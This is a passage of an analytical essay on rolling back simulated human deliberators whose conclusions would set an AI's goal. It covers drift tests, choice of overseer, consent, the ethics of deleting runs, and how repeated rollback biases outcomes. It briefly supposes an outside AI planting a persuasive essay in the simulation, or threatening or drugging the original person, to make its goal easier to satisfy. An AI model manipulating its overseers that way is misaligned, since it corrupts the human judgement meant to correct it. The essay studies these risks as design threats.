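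For novel or high-stakes decisions, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of a mind that has the original values. The copy has had no opportunity to drift, and it learns only what it needs to judge the case. Even this information could influence it, so the institution can start several copies, give them different summaries with the arguments in different orders, let some advise on how to inform the others, and have them all discuss the answer. For long research projects, copies that spend much less time on the subject would have to approve every insight.

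A fresh copy of the same person could work well as a judge of whether the deliberator in year 300 has lost their mind, and might know after an hour's conversation. A moral conclusion that took ten years to reach is harder to judge. A copy that reads a one-page summary may reject the conclusion because the reasons are missing, while a copy that studies all the reasons repeats the deliberation, with the same risks.

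The institution can also put a question to many minds with slightly different backgrounds and take a majority vote, which removes drift that is effectively random. If each of 15 copies has an independent 10% chance of drifting, the chance that eight or more drift is about one in 30,000. But adding voters can make a wrong result more likely when the error comes from a weakness in the person, which the copies share. If a bad argument persuades each copy with a probability of 60%, a majority of 15 copies will accept it 79% of the time, and a majority of 101 will accept it 98% of the time.

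Voting also fails when there are too many possible answers. For example, no two copies are likely to write the same utility function. Finnveden and colleagues would instead have a few minds make proposals and require a majority to approve one as safe, even if it isn't the best.

They give three warning signs that a mind may have gone wrong:

- it endorses options that less-informed versions of itself strongly disagree with
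- it has disagreements that it can't resolve with minds whose experiences were somewhat different
- tools for reading its thoughts show doubts about the institution's original principles

Moral progress could produce all of these. People who learn something important often endorse what their younger selves would have rejected, and much of philosophers' work is doubting principles. Lasting disagreement is a sign of error only if sound thinkers eventually converge, which Finnveden and colleagues treat as possible but unsettled. If they don't, two healthy copies could disagree forever, and the overseer would keep rolling them back without correcting any error.

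The detailed discussion of how to interpret a stored goal is more careful, and gives three reasons to suspect drift. The first is that a mind's desires contradict values the original version stated so clearly that any sensible listener would notice. The second is that a less-informed version hears a limited but faithful summary and becomes confident that the later version has broken a rule the earlier one never wanted broken. The third is that the judgement depends on the order of the arguments, or on something else the mind thinks should be irrelevant. This third reason is probably the most useful for a deliberator, because it applies the deliberator's own standard and doesn't depend on which conclusion they reach.

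The test by summary is easier to abuse. Finnveden and colleagues concede in a footnote that leaving out crucial information can usually make a good decision sound terrible. They would therefore want either a strict definition of "faithful" or a very high bar before the less-informed version can declare the better-informed one wrong.

A supervisor can also check a mind's intentions rather than its values. In the original version, the supervisor checks whether a mind is still trying to do what a central authority wants. A designer could adapt this by checking whether the deliberator is still trying to find out what is good. This test would catch someone who has begun to write whatever will end the simulation soonest, but it would pass a sincere fanatic as well as someone who has honestly changed their mind.

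A deliberator who knows that certain opinions lead to a rollback may hide them. Finnveden and colleagues propose testing AI systems in simulated situations that the systems can't tell from real ones. An overseer could similarly question a copy of the deliberator and then delete it, leaving the original undisturbed. But Finnveden and colleagues say that some types of testing, and frequent resets, would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and the same concern likely applies to a faithful emulation of a person.

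The testers can drift too, because they may have to hear whatever changed the mind they are testing. If even a few of them suspect this has happened, the institution can reset both the tested mind and the testers. If the cause was a true but disturbing argument, the institution would be treating everyone who understood it as infected.

### When the safest course is to stop thinking

An argument might reliably lead supervisors to conclude that any mind exposed to it had gone wrong. Finnveden and colleagues say that an institution sufficiently afraid of drift could keep its minds away from the argument by building weak AI systems to recognize and block it. When the institution had to make a decision without the argument, it could choose an option that was inferior but clearly not catastrophic. It could also refuse to investigate any philosophical idea it didn't need, halting progress in philosophy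 altogether. Even an incoherent set of values might then survive, because nobody would examine it closely enough to find the incoherence.

An institution could even halt technological and social change, although it might then be unable to leave the Earth before the planet's end. Finnveden and colleagues hope that refusing to do philosophy would be uncommon. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to.

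An institution that exists to enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction can manage without new moral philosophy, but a deliberator's whole job is philosophy. If the overseer treats every change of values as suspect, the most successful deliberator is one who never starts deliberating.

An overseer could reach nearly the same position without intending to. Suppose that after each rollback they remove the book that seemed to cause it. After forty rollbacks, the deliberator's library lacks the forty books most likely to change their mind.

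### Whether the test needs the answer

To use rollback correctly, the designers have to know which changes of mind are improvements, and that looks like much of the knowledge they wanted the deliberator to supply. The criterion for rolling back also has to be as exact as Christiano's definition, so "roll back if corrupt" is too vague.

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, argues that AI systems that influence people's values must not change those values illegitimately or prevent them from changing legitimately. A designer who thinks only about madness will neglect the second duty.

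Asking another deliberator to work out a theory of good reflection beforehand doesn't solve the problem, because that deliberator could also go wrong and would need its own test.

Recognizing good reflection may be easier than doing it. Many people can check a mathematical proof they could never have found, and a designer could likewise recognize careful thought without knowing where it will lead. The comparison supports the idea of a test, but it makes moral reasoning seem easier to check than it is. Mathematicians can check one another's proofs because they agree on what counts as a valid step, and moral philosophers agree on much less.

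An overseer can recognize some failures with hardly any theory of good deliberation, just as a doctor can set a broken leg without knowing what makes a great athlete. If a deliberator no longer remembers the question, or types random letters for a week, something has clearly gone wrong. This argument is strong for madness and for accidents like spilled coffee, but a person persuaded by a clever bad argument may show no sign of breakdown.

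For those cases the designers could rely on procedural standards that people with very different moral views accept. A deliberator who meets them would:

- know the relevant facts, and not hold beliefs that an available check would refute
- hear the best case against a new view, and be able to describe the old view in terms its defenders would accept
- avoid deciding while exhausted, frightened or dependent on somebody who gains from the decision
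- reach the same conclusion when the arguments come in a different order
- remain free at every stage to stop, slow down or turn back

A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effects on well-being, can accept this list of standards, and so can a follower of Kant who thinks some actions are wrong whatever their effects. Each expects their own view to do well under fair conditions. Because both accept the list without knowing that it favours their side, the overseer has some reason to trust the standards.

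The list isn't neutral, though. Some religious believers regard a deliberate search for the best objections to their faith as a temptation to resist, and a deliberator who came to agree with them would fail. Opinions about the outcome can also easily enter a standard that appears to concern only procedure. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a patient who refuses life-saving treatment must be able to weigh the risk of death. If she describes the risk accurately and still refuses, an assessor has to decide whether she failed to weigh it or weighed it and gave it less importance than most people do. The assessor's own view of her choice can easily influence that decision.

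Coggon and Kong, in *From Best Interests to Better Interests*, argue that the Act is radically under-specified and that two of its principles are irreconcilable. The Act forbids anyone to infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision, but it also requires others to act in the best interests of a person who lacks capacity. Rollback combines similar commitments, since the overseer is supposed to respect conclusions that seem unwise but also has a duty to rescue a deliberator who has gone wrong. If a national legislature hasn't managed to reconcile these commitments for ordinary medical and financial decisions, a designer should not expect to reconcile them for the far future with a short list of procedural rules.

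### One change of mind with four possible histories

Imagine a deliberator who starts out firmly believing that a parent may save her own child from drowning even if she could save two strangers instead. No moral belief matters more to the deliberator. After ten years of thought, she gives it up and concludes that the parent should save the two strangers.

She might have reached this view by reading both sides, answering a hostile copy's objections and finding a sound argument. Or she might have done all this, but with a subtle mistake in the argument that neither she nor the copy noticed. Perhaps ten years of isolation left her so depressed that she stopped caring about her own children and couldn't see why anyone should favour theirs. Or perhaps an AI outside the simulation planted an essay designed to persuade her, because a goal that ignored family ties would be easier to satisfy.

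If each test works as intended, the results are:

| How she lost the belief | Test of the mind | Test of the process | Test of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Subtly mistaken argument | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Depression | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Planted essay | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A strict limit on distance from her earlier views gives the same result every time, so the overseer can't use it to determine which history occurred. The other tests correctly identify the depression and the planted essay, but none of them distinguishes the sound argument from the mistaken one. Somebody would have to find the mistake to do that, and the deliberator's purpose is to find mistakes in moral arguments.

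The overseer should therefore treat the first two histories alike, and keeping both seems better than discarding both. If the argument is mistaken, a rollback erases it before anyone learns what was wrong with it, and the restored deliberator may well find it again. Another copy could spend a year looking for the flaw instead. This safeguard is weaker if people seldom abandon the mistaken view once they hold it, but rolling back for that reason would erase the sound argument too.

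Real tests would be less clear-cut than the table. Losing a cherished belief is painful, so a deliberator who reached the new view soundly might spend months in a state that looks like depression. The record would show whether the low mood began before or after she changed her mind. A depression that began only afterward can hardly have caused the change, though the timing alone wouldn't settle the matter.

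A fresh copy of her would react very differently depending on how the later deliberator's opinion was summarized. The copy would probably be horrified by "She would let her own daughter drown to save two strangers", but might agree with "She thinks that other people's children matter as much as her own". Both summaries accurately describe the same opinion, but only the first would produce the warning sign about less-informed versions.

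A strange conclusion might still be a reason to examine the mind and the process more closely. But if only runs with strange conclusions are examined this closely, they will also produce most of the false alarms. Examining every run equally closely would be fairer, and an examiner can do most of this without knowing what the deliberator concluded.

The test must also set how sure the overseer has to be that a run is corrupt before rolling it back. *Mental incapacity implications of the Law Commission report* describes a proposal that the law should presume people capable and require whoever alleges incapacity to show that it is more likely than not. The threshold would be lower if the overseer simply chose whichever run was less likely to be corrupt. If one new run in five goes wrong, the overseer would restart whenever the current run's chance of corruption was above 20%. But an overseer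 who dislikes a conclusion may sincerely put that chance at 40% when it is really 10%, and would then roll back a run that was safer than its replacement. The legal standard would prevent this, but it would also keep some runs that really do have a 40% chance of being corrupt.

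## Choosing who applies the test

Applying any rollback threshold, whether 20% or 50%, requires an estimate of the chance that a run is corrupt. That estimate could come from a committee outside the simulation, a rule in the definition, an early snapshot of the deliberator, a panel of copies, the deliberators themselves, or the living person whose brain the engineers scanned.

### Outsiders and fixed rules

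Members of an outside committee haven't spent three centuries with the arguments that may have won over the deliberator. They can compare all the runs, call in a psychiatrist, and respond to failures nobody predicted. But the committee has to last as long as the simulation does, and a government that wanted a different goal for the AI would know whom to pressure. Its members also hold the opinions of their own time, which the designers hoped to improve on.

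How much harm those opinions do depends on the committee's powers. Under coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI would pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. A person called the Last Judge would review the expected result and could only approve or veto it. One veto can stop a catastrophe, but it doesn't let the judge keep asking until a result pleases him, as an overseer who can order any number of new runs could.

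No one can bribe or persuade a fixed rule, and anyone can read it before the first run. But whoever writes the rule has to define something most people can only recognize. Armstrong's *Why we need a theory of human values* describes this difficulty for methods that infer what people value from their choices, statements or regrets. People are good at knowing when to discount such evidence. They don't expect candour in a political debate, and they understand that an observer who assumed baseball players want to win would have misread the 1919 Chicago White Sox, some of whom were trying to lose. But this skill doesn't give them a formal definition, and they don't always agree about the cases. For example, Armstrong notes that some economists deny that mental illness exists.

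A rule that works for ordinary people may also fail inside the simulation. Armstrong imagines a town whose only weather is bright sunshine and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature each distinguish the two equally well, until the first rainy day, when they no longer agree. In ordinary life, sleeping badly, contradicting oneself and avoiding friends often go together, so a rule could use any of them to detect a breakdown. These signs may not occur together in a deliberator who never needs to sleep and whose only friends are copies, and whoever wrote the rule won't have decided which one matters. A fixed rule is therefore best for checking memory, arithmetic and breaches of isolation, while somebody with judgement has to check the rest.

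### The person's earlier self

An early snapshot of the deliberator has had no chance to drift, but it knows much less than the later version it would judge. Few people would want their sixteen-year-old self to be able to veto the opinions they hold at sixty.

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), gives reasons to distrust both selves. Some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. In her best-known example, someone has the chance to become a vampire. Their friends have all done it, and say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand why. The human can't imagine the life well enough to value it, and the friends' enthusiasm is hard to use as evidence because becoming vampires may have caused it. A snapshot who interviews their own successor from year 300 is in much the same position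 as the human.

Paul suggests that it can be rational to make such a choice in order to discover what the new life is like and who one will become. A person who volunteered for centuries of reflection presumably wanted something like this, so it would be odd for their earlier self to demand afterwards that the discoveries match their original tastes. But volunteering to discover new values doesn't imply consent to every way of acquiring them.

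*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of them would value. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. Galaxy Joe says these patterns are kind of like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously severe mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become an alien.

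A later self's approval of their own history is almost worthless as evidence, even if they are as confident as Galaxy Joe, because anyone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make them regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. But if the earlier self makes the final judgment, their present ideas about good reflection can't be corrected. As Carlsmith points out, some people would happily choose a process that locked in their false beliefs early.

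The earlier self's reaction provides some evidence. Suppose one run in five is corrupt, and the earlier self rejects 90% of corrupt conclusions but also 60% of sound ones, because centuries of good thinking tend to produce surprises. A rejection then raises the chance of corruption only from 20% to 27%, while an approval lowers it to 6%. With these invented figures, approval is stronger evidence than rejection, unless the later self has become very good at persuading the earlier one.

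There may also be no single later self for the snapshot to assess. Carlsmith imagines someone who meets Suzy, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If idealized reflection depends on chance events like these, two healthy runs from the same snapshot can reach very different values, and an earlier self's preference for one doesn't show that the other is faulty. Carlsmith does expect some agreement among his possible successors, for example that hardly any would devote themselves to eating bricks.

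The strongest case for giving the earlier self authority is that they are like a client. They asked the question and accepted the conditions, so they are well placed to judge whether the later self is still working on that question and has kept to those conditions. They have no special knowledge of the answer. A sensible designer would therefore let the earlier self demand an investigation, but not order a rollback merely because the answer appalled them.

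### Whether the people inside can correct themselves

Commenters on *Why we need a theory of human values* discuss whether the simulated people need anyone else to correct them. One asks why Armstrong wouldn't expect Christiano's virtual humans to find out what human values fundamentally are, since they would be trying as hard as they could, and how anyone else could do better if they failed.

Armstrong replies that people can already describe ways the process might fail. Their surroundings or social pressure might twist the simulated humans, or the simulated humans might fall for a "siren world", a possible future that looks irresistible but hides something terrible. He concludes that the result of the process can't define human values, because outsiders can foresee such failures. A better theory of values might let designers automate the check for failure and include it in the definition.

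This is a good argument against saying that the deliberator's conclusion is right by definition. But it doesn't show that outsiders would be better at detecting a failure, which is what matters for choosing an overseer.

Another reply is that the people inside can foresee the same failures, so they have a reason to develop a theory of what might go wrong, quarantine parts of their own process, and inspect those parts from outside. Anticipating a failure would then be enough to remove it, provided that it can be fixed by noticing it.

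Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Twelve copies of the deliberator could quarantine the book by letting one copy read it while the other eleven avoid it and question her for a month. If she becomes cruel or incoherent, they can restore her to her state before she read it and lock up the book. This is already a rollback, with the deliberators as overseers. It should work well against a sudden change that affects one copy at a time.

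Armstrong calls the quarantine reply an almost fully general counterargument, because it leaves every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of the failures, and he doesn't trust idealized people other than him to think of them, or to do so before altering themselves. Other people will think of failures he missed. He infers that the simulation would need a huge number of different people, which would make it more likely to fail through bad social dynamics unless somebody designed it carefully beforehand.

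The worry about missing ideas is the weaker part of Armstrong's answer, because designers can put a list of known failures, including those he describes, in the simulated library. Another commenter similarly suggests that the participants might need only a critical core of considerations from which they could work out the rest, and Armstrong agrees. His point about timing is stronger. If a community of copies punishes dissent a little more harshly each decade, and everyone's views shift at about the same speed, the inspectors will be as comfortable with the latest punishment as the people they inspect. A chapter on value drift in their library could teach them that groups drift, but they could still fail to notice that their own group has.

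A fresh copy from the first day, woken each decade to look around, would probably be horrified by the punishments. This would work only if the later community couldn't cancel the inspection or write a misleading briefing. The protection would come from an arrangement that somebody made before the community changed, and it matters little whether that person was inside or outside the simulation.

At the end of the thread, a commenter asks why people today are better placed to solve these problems than their simulated successors. Armstrong answers that people today understand the pressures on themselves much better than those on the simulated people, and that they agree more strongly with their present values. He would therefore settle the value questions early and leave the technical ones to the successors. Only the first reason favors the present, because people at any time agree with the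 values they have. This includes a deliberator in year 300 who has gone badly wrong.

A separate panel of copies would at least not be judging its own work, but a majority vote doesn't remove weaknesses that all the copies share. Putting different people on the panel would help with that, but it would also create more politics. Ten members form 45 pairs who could become allies or enemies, and a hundred form 4,950. To prevent century-long factions, the designers could save snapshots of many volunteers and wake a fresh jury of twelve for each case.

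### The living original

The person whose brain the engineers scanned might seem to have the strongest claim to apply the test, since the deliberator is supposed to be thinking on her behalf. Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) also gives the original person a central role. He suspects that emulating a person, or building something that gradually becomes an emulation of her, may be the only way to make a more intelligent agent that wants what she wants.

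Wyeth is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original. He thinks near-perfect loyalty is possible for only some people. Even for them, an emulation from a single scan would tend to drift from the original's state of mind. It would have to keep studying her just to understand her goals perfectly, let alone share them. Wyeth suspects that near-perfect loyalty would usually decay into the weaker kind, or worse. This is informed guesswork, because nobody has a human emulation to observe.

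His remedy suits his purpose better than it suits a deliberator. An emulation meant to serve its original does so less well whenever it misunderstands her, but a deliberator has to be able to disagree with her. If the deliberator kept studying her and correcting every difference, it would end up with her current opinions, which the designers could have obtained by asking her. She can still say whether she trusts the person the deliberator has become, and she might notice oddities that no psychiatrist would.

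Speed is also a practical problem. Wyeth mentions that running an emulation 10,000 times faster than everything else might drive it insane. At that speed, a simulated century takes less than four days, and an hour's conversation with the original lasts more than a year for the deliberator. The engineers could pause the simulation whenever the original needed to think. At ten times normal speed, she would have time to follow the deliberation, but five centuries of it would take fifty years. She might die or develop dementia before the end, and her own values would change during that time.

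More seriously, if the AI is already running and its goal depends on her verdicts, it has a motive to persuade, threaten or drug her. The designers isolated the simulation to prevent this kind of influence. An early snapshot has almost the same values as the original, and the AI can't contact it. The living person is therefore most useful before the AI starts, when she can approve the setting and, if the engineers have finished the simulation by then, examine its result.

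Carlsmith would probably give her a right of refusal even if every test went well. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject this self's authority. He prefers to treat idealized selves as advisers, whom a person can follow or ignore. But an AI that pursues the deliberator's conclusion as its goal isn't treating it as advice, so she would have to refuse before the AI acted.

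### Who reviews the overseer

Whoever applies the test can also go wrong. Armstrong parodies the obvious response, which is to find the human with the best judgement, work out when that judgement is least biased and how to present the information impartially, and then automate all of it. He breaks off with "Stop that. It's silly." His alternative is a theory of human values good enough to resolve such questions directly. Somebody would still have to judge whether the theory was correct, so the regress remains, but many people could examine the theory for years before anything depended on it.

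Carlsmith runs into the same regress when he tries to define what is valuable. One candidate is whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years, provided that they never take a step of reasoning that another ten copies wouldn't endorse after thinking about it for a thousand years. But the definition could just as well require a hundred copies, a billion years or another level of checking. He compares this to an army in which nobody can move until their supervisors arrive, and there is always room for more supervisors. He adds that the problem arises only for a process whose output constitutes the truth about value, so someone who just wants a process that is better than the alternatives can stop extending it.

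A calculation suggests that a few reviewers are enough. Suppose the overseer misjudges 1% of runs because of a blind spot that every similar reviewer shares, and another 9% for other reasons. If each further reviewer catches 80% of the remaining mistakes of the second kind and introduces none, the total error rate falls from 10% to 2.8% with one reviewer, 1.4% with two and 1.1% with three, but never below 1%. A different kind of reviewer, without the blind spot, would do more good than a long series of similar ones.

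Nobody reviews the final reviewer, so it is safest to give that person little power to choose the answer. A final reviewer who can only halt the process might cause a serious delay, but can't keep ordering runs until one reaches the conclusion they prefer. The designers then have to specify what the AI should do after a halt, or it may have no usable goal.

### Agreeing in advance to a rollback

Before the scan, the original could settle part of the question of authority by agreeing to let an overseer restore her later self to an earlier state. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian with socialist ideals who will inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and can be changed only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to, and to regard the man who begs as a corrupted later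 self.

In this story the wife is the overseer, and the loss of an ideal is the criterion for restoring an earlier state. If her husband has merely become greedy by the age of fifty, she should probably keep her promise. If he has learned that the gift would cause a famine, she shouldn't, but his instructions make no exception for that. An agreement to be rolled back would be better if it specified the conditions that justify a restoration, instead of the conclusions the volunteer must not reach. The volunteer could ask the overseer to restore her if she forgets the question or receives a message from outside, and could refuse to let anyone restore her merely for ceasing to be a socialist.

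Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, explain why consent is difficult to obtain from an emulation. Their fictional example is Emma, whom a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company erases her memories after undesirable choices, adjusts her mind, and frequently rolls her back to more productive states. Emma gains the ability to consent only through this process, so she can't consent to it until it is well under way. A deliberator copied from one adult mostly avoids this difficulty, because the adult can consent before the scan.

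Bradley and Saad's other objections apply more directly. Consent has to be informed, but the company needs to deceive Emma to test her. A volunteer for deliberation could agree to secret tests in general without knowing when they will happen, as volunteers for psychology experiments sometimes do. Bradley and Saad also want stronger evidence of consent when a treatment isn't mainly for the person's own benefit, as with donating a kidney to a stranger. Centuries of isolated thought for the sake of everybody else would surely require that stronger evidence.

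Their final objection is that Emma's earlier consent doesn't guarantee that she would still consent later, because her mind changes so much. A kidney donor can withdraw consent until the operation begins. If the deliberator can withdraw it in year 300, one whose reasoning has gone wrong may well do so to protect a bad conclusion. But if withdrawal isn't allowed, a sound deliberator can't stop a false alarm from getting them deleted. The designers could let deliberators refuse deletion without giving them the right to have their conclusions used. The overseer would then ignore the run and start another from the snapshot, while the person who objected went on living in their own simulation.

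### The people in the discarded runs

Without an arrangement like that, a rollback may end somebody's life. Bradley and Saad accept that a person may survive having some memories erased, but they argue that completely deleting a copy of Emma would usually be seriously wrong by ordinary moral standards. The more years of work and friendship a rollback erases, the harder it is to describe the restored deliberator as the same person with some memories missing. So a deeper rollback probably does more moral harm as well as discarding more thinking.

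Bradley and Saad reject self-defence as an excuse for destroying Emma, partly because her makers created the danger themselves. An overseer has an even weaker excuse. A corrupt deliberator is dangerous only because the AI would adopt their conclusion, and the overseer can prevent that by ignoring it. A wonderful life for the deliberator in the surviving run doesn't make up for the other runs either, just as, in Bradley and Saad's comparison, a thief doesn't repair the wrong by giving a generous gift to a stranger.

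Nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to give at least a 50% probability to Emma's being conscious and having moral interests. They think it would be unreasonable, on present evidence, to give less than a 1% probability to her interests mattering as much as an ordinary human's. Forty discarded runs of a century each would contain 4,000 years of experience. Even at 1%, that is equivalent in expectation to 40 years of human life, and at 50% it is equivalent to 2,000. These totals measure the amount of life at stake rather than the harm done, since many of the years might have been happy, but they are large enough that the designers need to justify each extra run.

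Keeping the final state of every discarded run would avoid irreversible deletion. Bradley and Saad consider backups for Emma but object that backups risk multiplying wrongful creation, and that nobody has explained what would stop a company from eventually destroying them. For a deliberator, saving the states is easier than the decision someone would later have to make about whether to restart forty versions of one person, some of them mad, in a world that had rejected all their conclusions.

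If the simulation exists only as a definition, perhaps nobody lives through the discarded runs. But an AI that works out the result by simulating those runs in detail could still create the people in them, and it would have more runs to simulate under a rule that allows forty attempts.

An overseer who thinks that each rollback kills someone will hesitate to order one, which prevents some false alarms but also lets some corrupt runs through. To keep this concern from influencing the overseer's judgement, the designers could have the overseer decide only whether a conclusion counts, and make someone else responsible for what happens to the person who reached it.

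## Calculating what repeated rollback selects for

An overseer who decides only whether a conclusion counts can, after several reviews, have a very large influence over what that conclusion is. Anyone who knows the acceptance rates can calculate this influence. Nobody has measured such rates, so the probabilities in the examples below are illustrations, but the formulas hold whatever the true rates are.

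### How discarded runs change the odds

Let p(x) be the probability that a run from a given snapshot ends in conclusion x, and a(x) the acceptance rate for runs that end that way. A run ends in x and is accepted with probability p(x)a(x). Summing this over all possible conclusions gives Z, the overall acceptance rate. If the overseer keeps restarting until a run is accepted, the final result is x with probability p(x)a(x)/Z, and the process takes 1/Z runs on average.

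If a(x) is the same for every conclusion, it cancels out and the probabilities don't change. This is true even if the overseer rejects 99 runs in 100, as long as the rejections don't depend on what the runs conclude. Rejecting even a few runs changes the probabilities if all the rejections fall on one conclusion.

Computer scientists use the same procedure deliberately and call it rejection sampling. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* as the simplest unbiased way to make a language model follow a rule, such as a file format. Engineers draw complete outputs from the model and discard those that break the rule, and the valid outputs keep their original proportions to one another. This is less reassuring for rollback, because repeated restarts enforce everything behind the overseer's decisions equally well.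 A rule about file formats contains only what the engineers want, while an overseer's decisions combine a wish to remove madness with anything else that makes the overseer uneasy.

The method can also be slow. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that there is no guarantee about how many outputs must be rejected before a valid one appears. For rollback, this slowness is an advantage, because an overseer can't shift the result far without discarding many runs. Since a(x) is never more than 1, no conclusion's share can grow by a factor of more than 1/Z.

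The total shift has a similar limit. We can measure it by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here the divergence is the average, over surviving runs, of the base-2 logarithm of how much more common each outcome has become. It is measured in bits and can't exceed log2(1/Z), so an overseer who discards half the runs shifts the distribution by at most one bit, and one who discards seven in eight shifts it by at most three. The shift reaches this limit when the overseer keeps every run in one group of outcomes and discards all others. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a paper about storing uncertain readings of scanned text, derives that result in an appendix.

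A designer could therefore run many trial deliberations, count the rollbacks, and calculate an upper bound on the selection without knowing anything about the overseer's opinions. But a low bound doesn't protect rare conclusions. An overseer who rolls back one run in a hundred shifts the distribution by less than 0.015 bits, but can still eliminate a conclusion that appears in only one run in a hundred. Designers who want centuries of thought because it might produce something almost nobody believes today may lose the conclusion they were hoping for.

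Another common way to select outputs is best-of-n, in which a developer generates n answers and keeps the highest rated. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines the usual formula for how far this shifts the distribution of answers, log(n) − (n−1)/n, with natural logarithms. For ten answers, the formula gives about 1.4 nats, or 2.0 bits. An overseer who accepts only the top tenth of runs also needs ten runs on average, but shifts the distribution by 3.3 bits. A strict pass mark can therefore select more strongly than keeping the best of the same number of runs.

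### One review, then ten

In this example, runs reach two conclusions equally often, F, which the overseer favours, and U, which the overseer doesn't. One run in five is corrupt, whichever conclusion it reaches. The overseer rejects 80% of corrupt runs, 5% of sound runs that conclude F, and 30% of sound runs that conclude U. Whether real overseers treat unwelcome conclusions so differently is an empirical question.

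The overseer keeps 80% of F runs (76% sound and 4% corrupt) and 60% of U runs (56% sound and 4% corrupt). Overall, 70% of runs survive, so getting a result takes 1.4 runs on average. Corruption falls from 20% of all runs to 5.7% of surviving runs, while the share of F rises from 50% to 57%. Most designers would probably accept that increase in F in exchange for less corruption.

Now the deliberation continues through ten stretches, with a review after each. The deliberator starts leaning towards F or U before the first review and keeps that lean. Each stretch has its own 20% chance of being corrupt, and if any review fails, the overseer returns the deliberator to the beginning, before the lean formed. A deliberator leaning towards F passes all ten reviews 10.7% of the time, and one leaning towards U passes them 0.6% of the time. Of the deliberations that pass all ten reviews, 95% conclude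 F.

These reviews still achieve much of what the designers wanted. Without them, 89% of ten-stretch deliberations would contain at least one corrupt stretch, but only 41% of the survivors do. However, the reviews have also nearly decided between F and U, without the overseer doing anything that would look outrageous in the record. At any one review, a deliberator leaning towards U fails 40% of the time and one leaning towards F fails 20% of the time, a difference that an auditor who looked at a few dozen decisions might not notice.

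The calculation assumes that each review is independent of the others, which is pessimistic if the same person conducts them all. If the overseer's false alarms are instead perfectly consistent, a deliberator whose sound thinking passes once will never trigger a false alarm later. Nearly all the selection then happens at the first review, and F ends up with 58%. Real overseers would fall somewhere in between. Appointing a new committee every fifty years would bring the result closer to 95%, because each committee could raise new false alarms about U. Designers might well rotate committees this way to make the process fairer.

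### The snapshot decides what is up for selection

Suppose that after a failed review the overseer goes back only as far as the last review the deliberator passed, and retries as often as necessary. The lean has already formed by then, so every retry starts from the same lean. A deliberator who leans towards U fails more often but eventually passes, so the final share of F is still 50%. U runs take 16.7 stretches on average to get through ten reviews, and F runs take 12.5. This policy also requires much less simulation, with an average of about 15 stretches before one deliberation survives, compared with about 61 when the overseer always returns to the beginning.

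An overseer with limited patience will produce something between these results. The table shows the outcomes when the overseer allows a fixed number of attempts at each review and returns to the beginning if they all fail.

| Attempts allowed at each review | F passes a review | U passes a review | Final share of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| 2 | 96% | 84% | 79% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 93.6% | 64% |
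| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In this example, the number of attempts changes the final share of F by up to 45 percentage points, even though an engineer might treat it as a technical setting and choose it to save computing time. A time limit on the whole project has a similar effect, since deliberators who lean towards U are more likely to run out of time.

This makes it harder to choose how far to roll back. Older snapshots are worth trying when recent ones keep failing, but restoring one from before the deliberator's lean formed lets the lean form again, perhaps differently. Deliberators who lean towards U fail more often, so the overseer will restore those older snapshots more often for them, even while following a fixed sequence of depths in good faith.

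Staying with recent snapshots also has a drawback, which engineers have encountered in language models that write code. A common technique, constrained decoding, blocks any next piece of text that would break a rule, and the model chooses among the rest. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li et al., 2025) describes a model that has to call a function for finding the rank of a matrix. Its first choice, matrix_rank, no longer exists in the current version of the software. Its second choice, linalg.matrix_rank, exists and is correct. But the model usually begins by writing "matrix", which the rule allows because other valid names start that way. When the rule then blocks "rank", the model can't go back and change "matrix", so it usually writes matrix_power, which does something else. The rule raises the probability of that name from 0.20% to 57.70%.

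A deliberator can get stuck in the same way. Suppose half of all deliberators adopt a principle early on, and 99% of their runs then fail review, while 90% of the other deliberators' runs pass. With unlimited retries from a snapshot taken after the principle is adopted, half the final results still come from deliberators who hold it, but all of those results come from the 1% of their runs that the overseer would accept. Without review, such runs would make up only 0.5% of the total, and they may represent the deliberator's thinking about as well as matrix_power represented the model's intention.

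Li and colleagues propose going back further when most possible continuations are invalid. In the example, their program keeps the word "matrix" with a probability of about 0.9% and otherwise starts over, and they prove that the method restores the right proportions among valid outputs. This is clearly correct for code, because a function that doesn't exist is useless. A designer of rollback can't copy the method so easily, because when nearly everything that follows from a principle fails review, the principle may be mistaken or the overseer may be prejudiced against it. If the overseer is prejudiced, going back further gives that prejudice its full effect.

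### A lean that builds up gradually

In the examples so far, the deliberator develops one lean early. Many changes of view are more gradual, and shallow rollback offers no protection in those cases.

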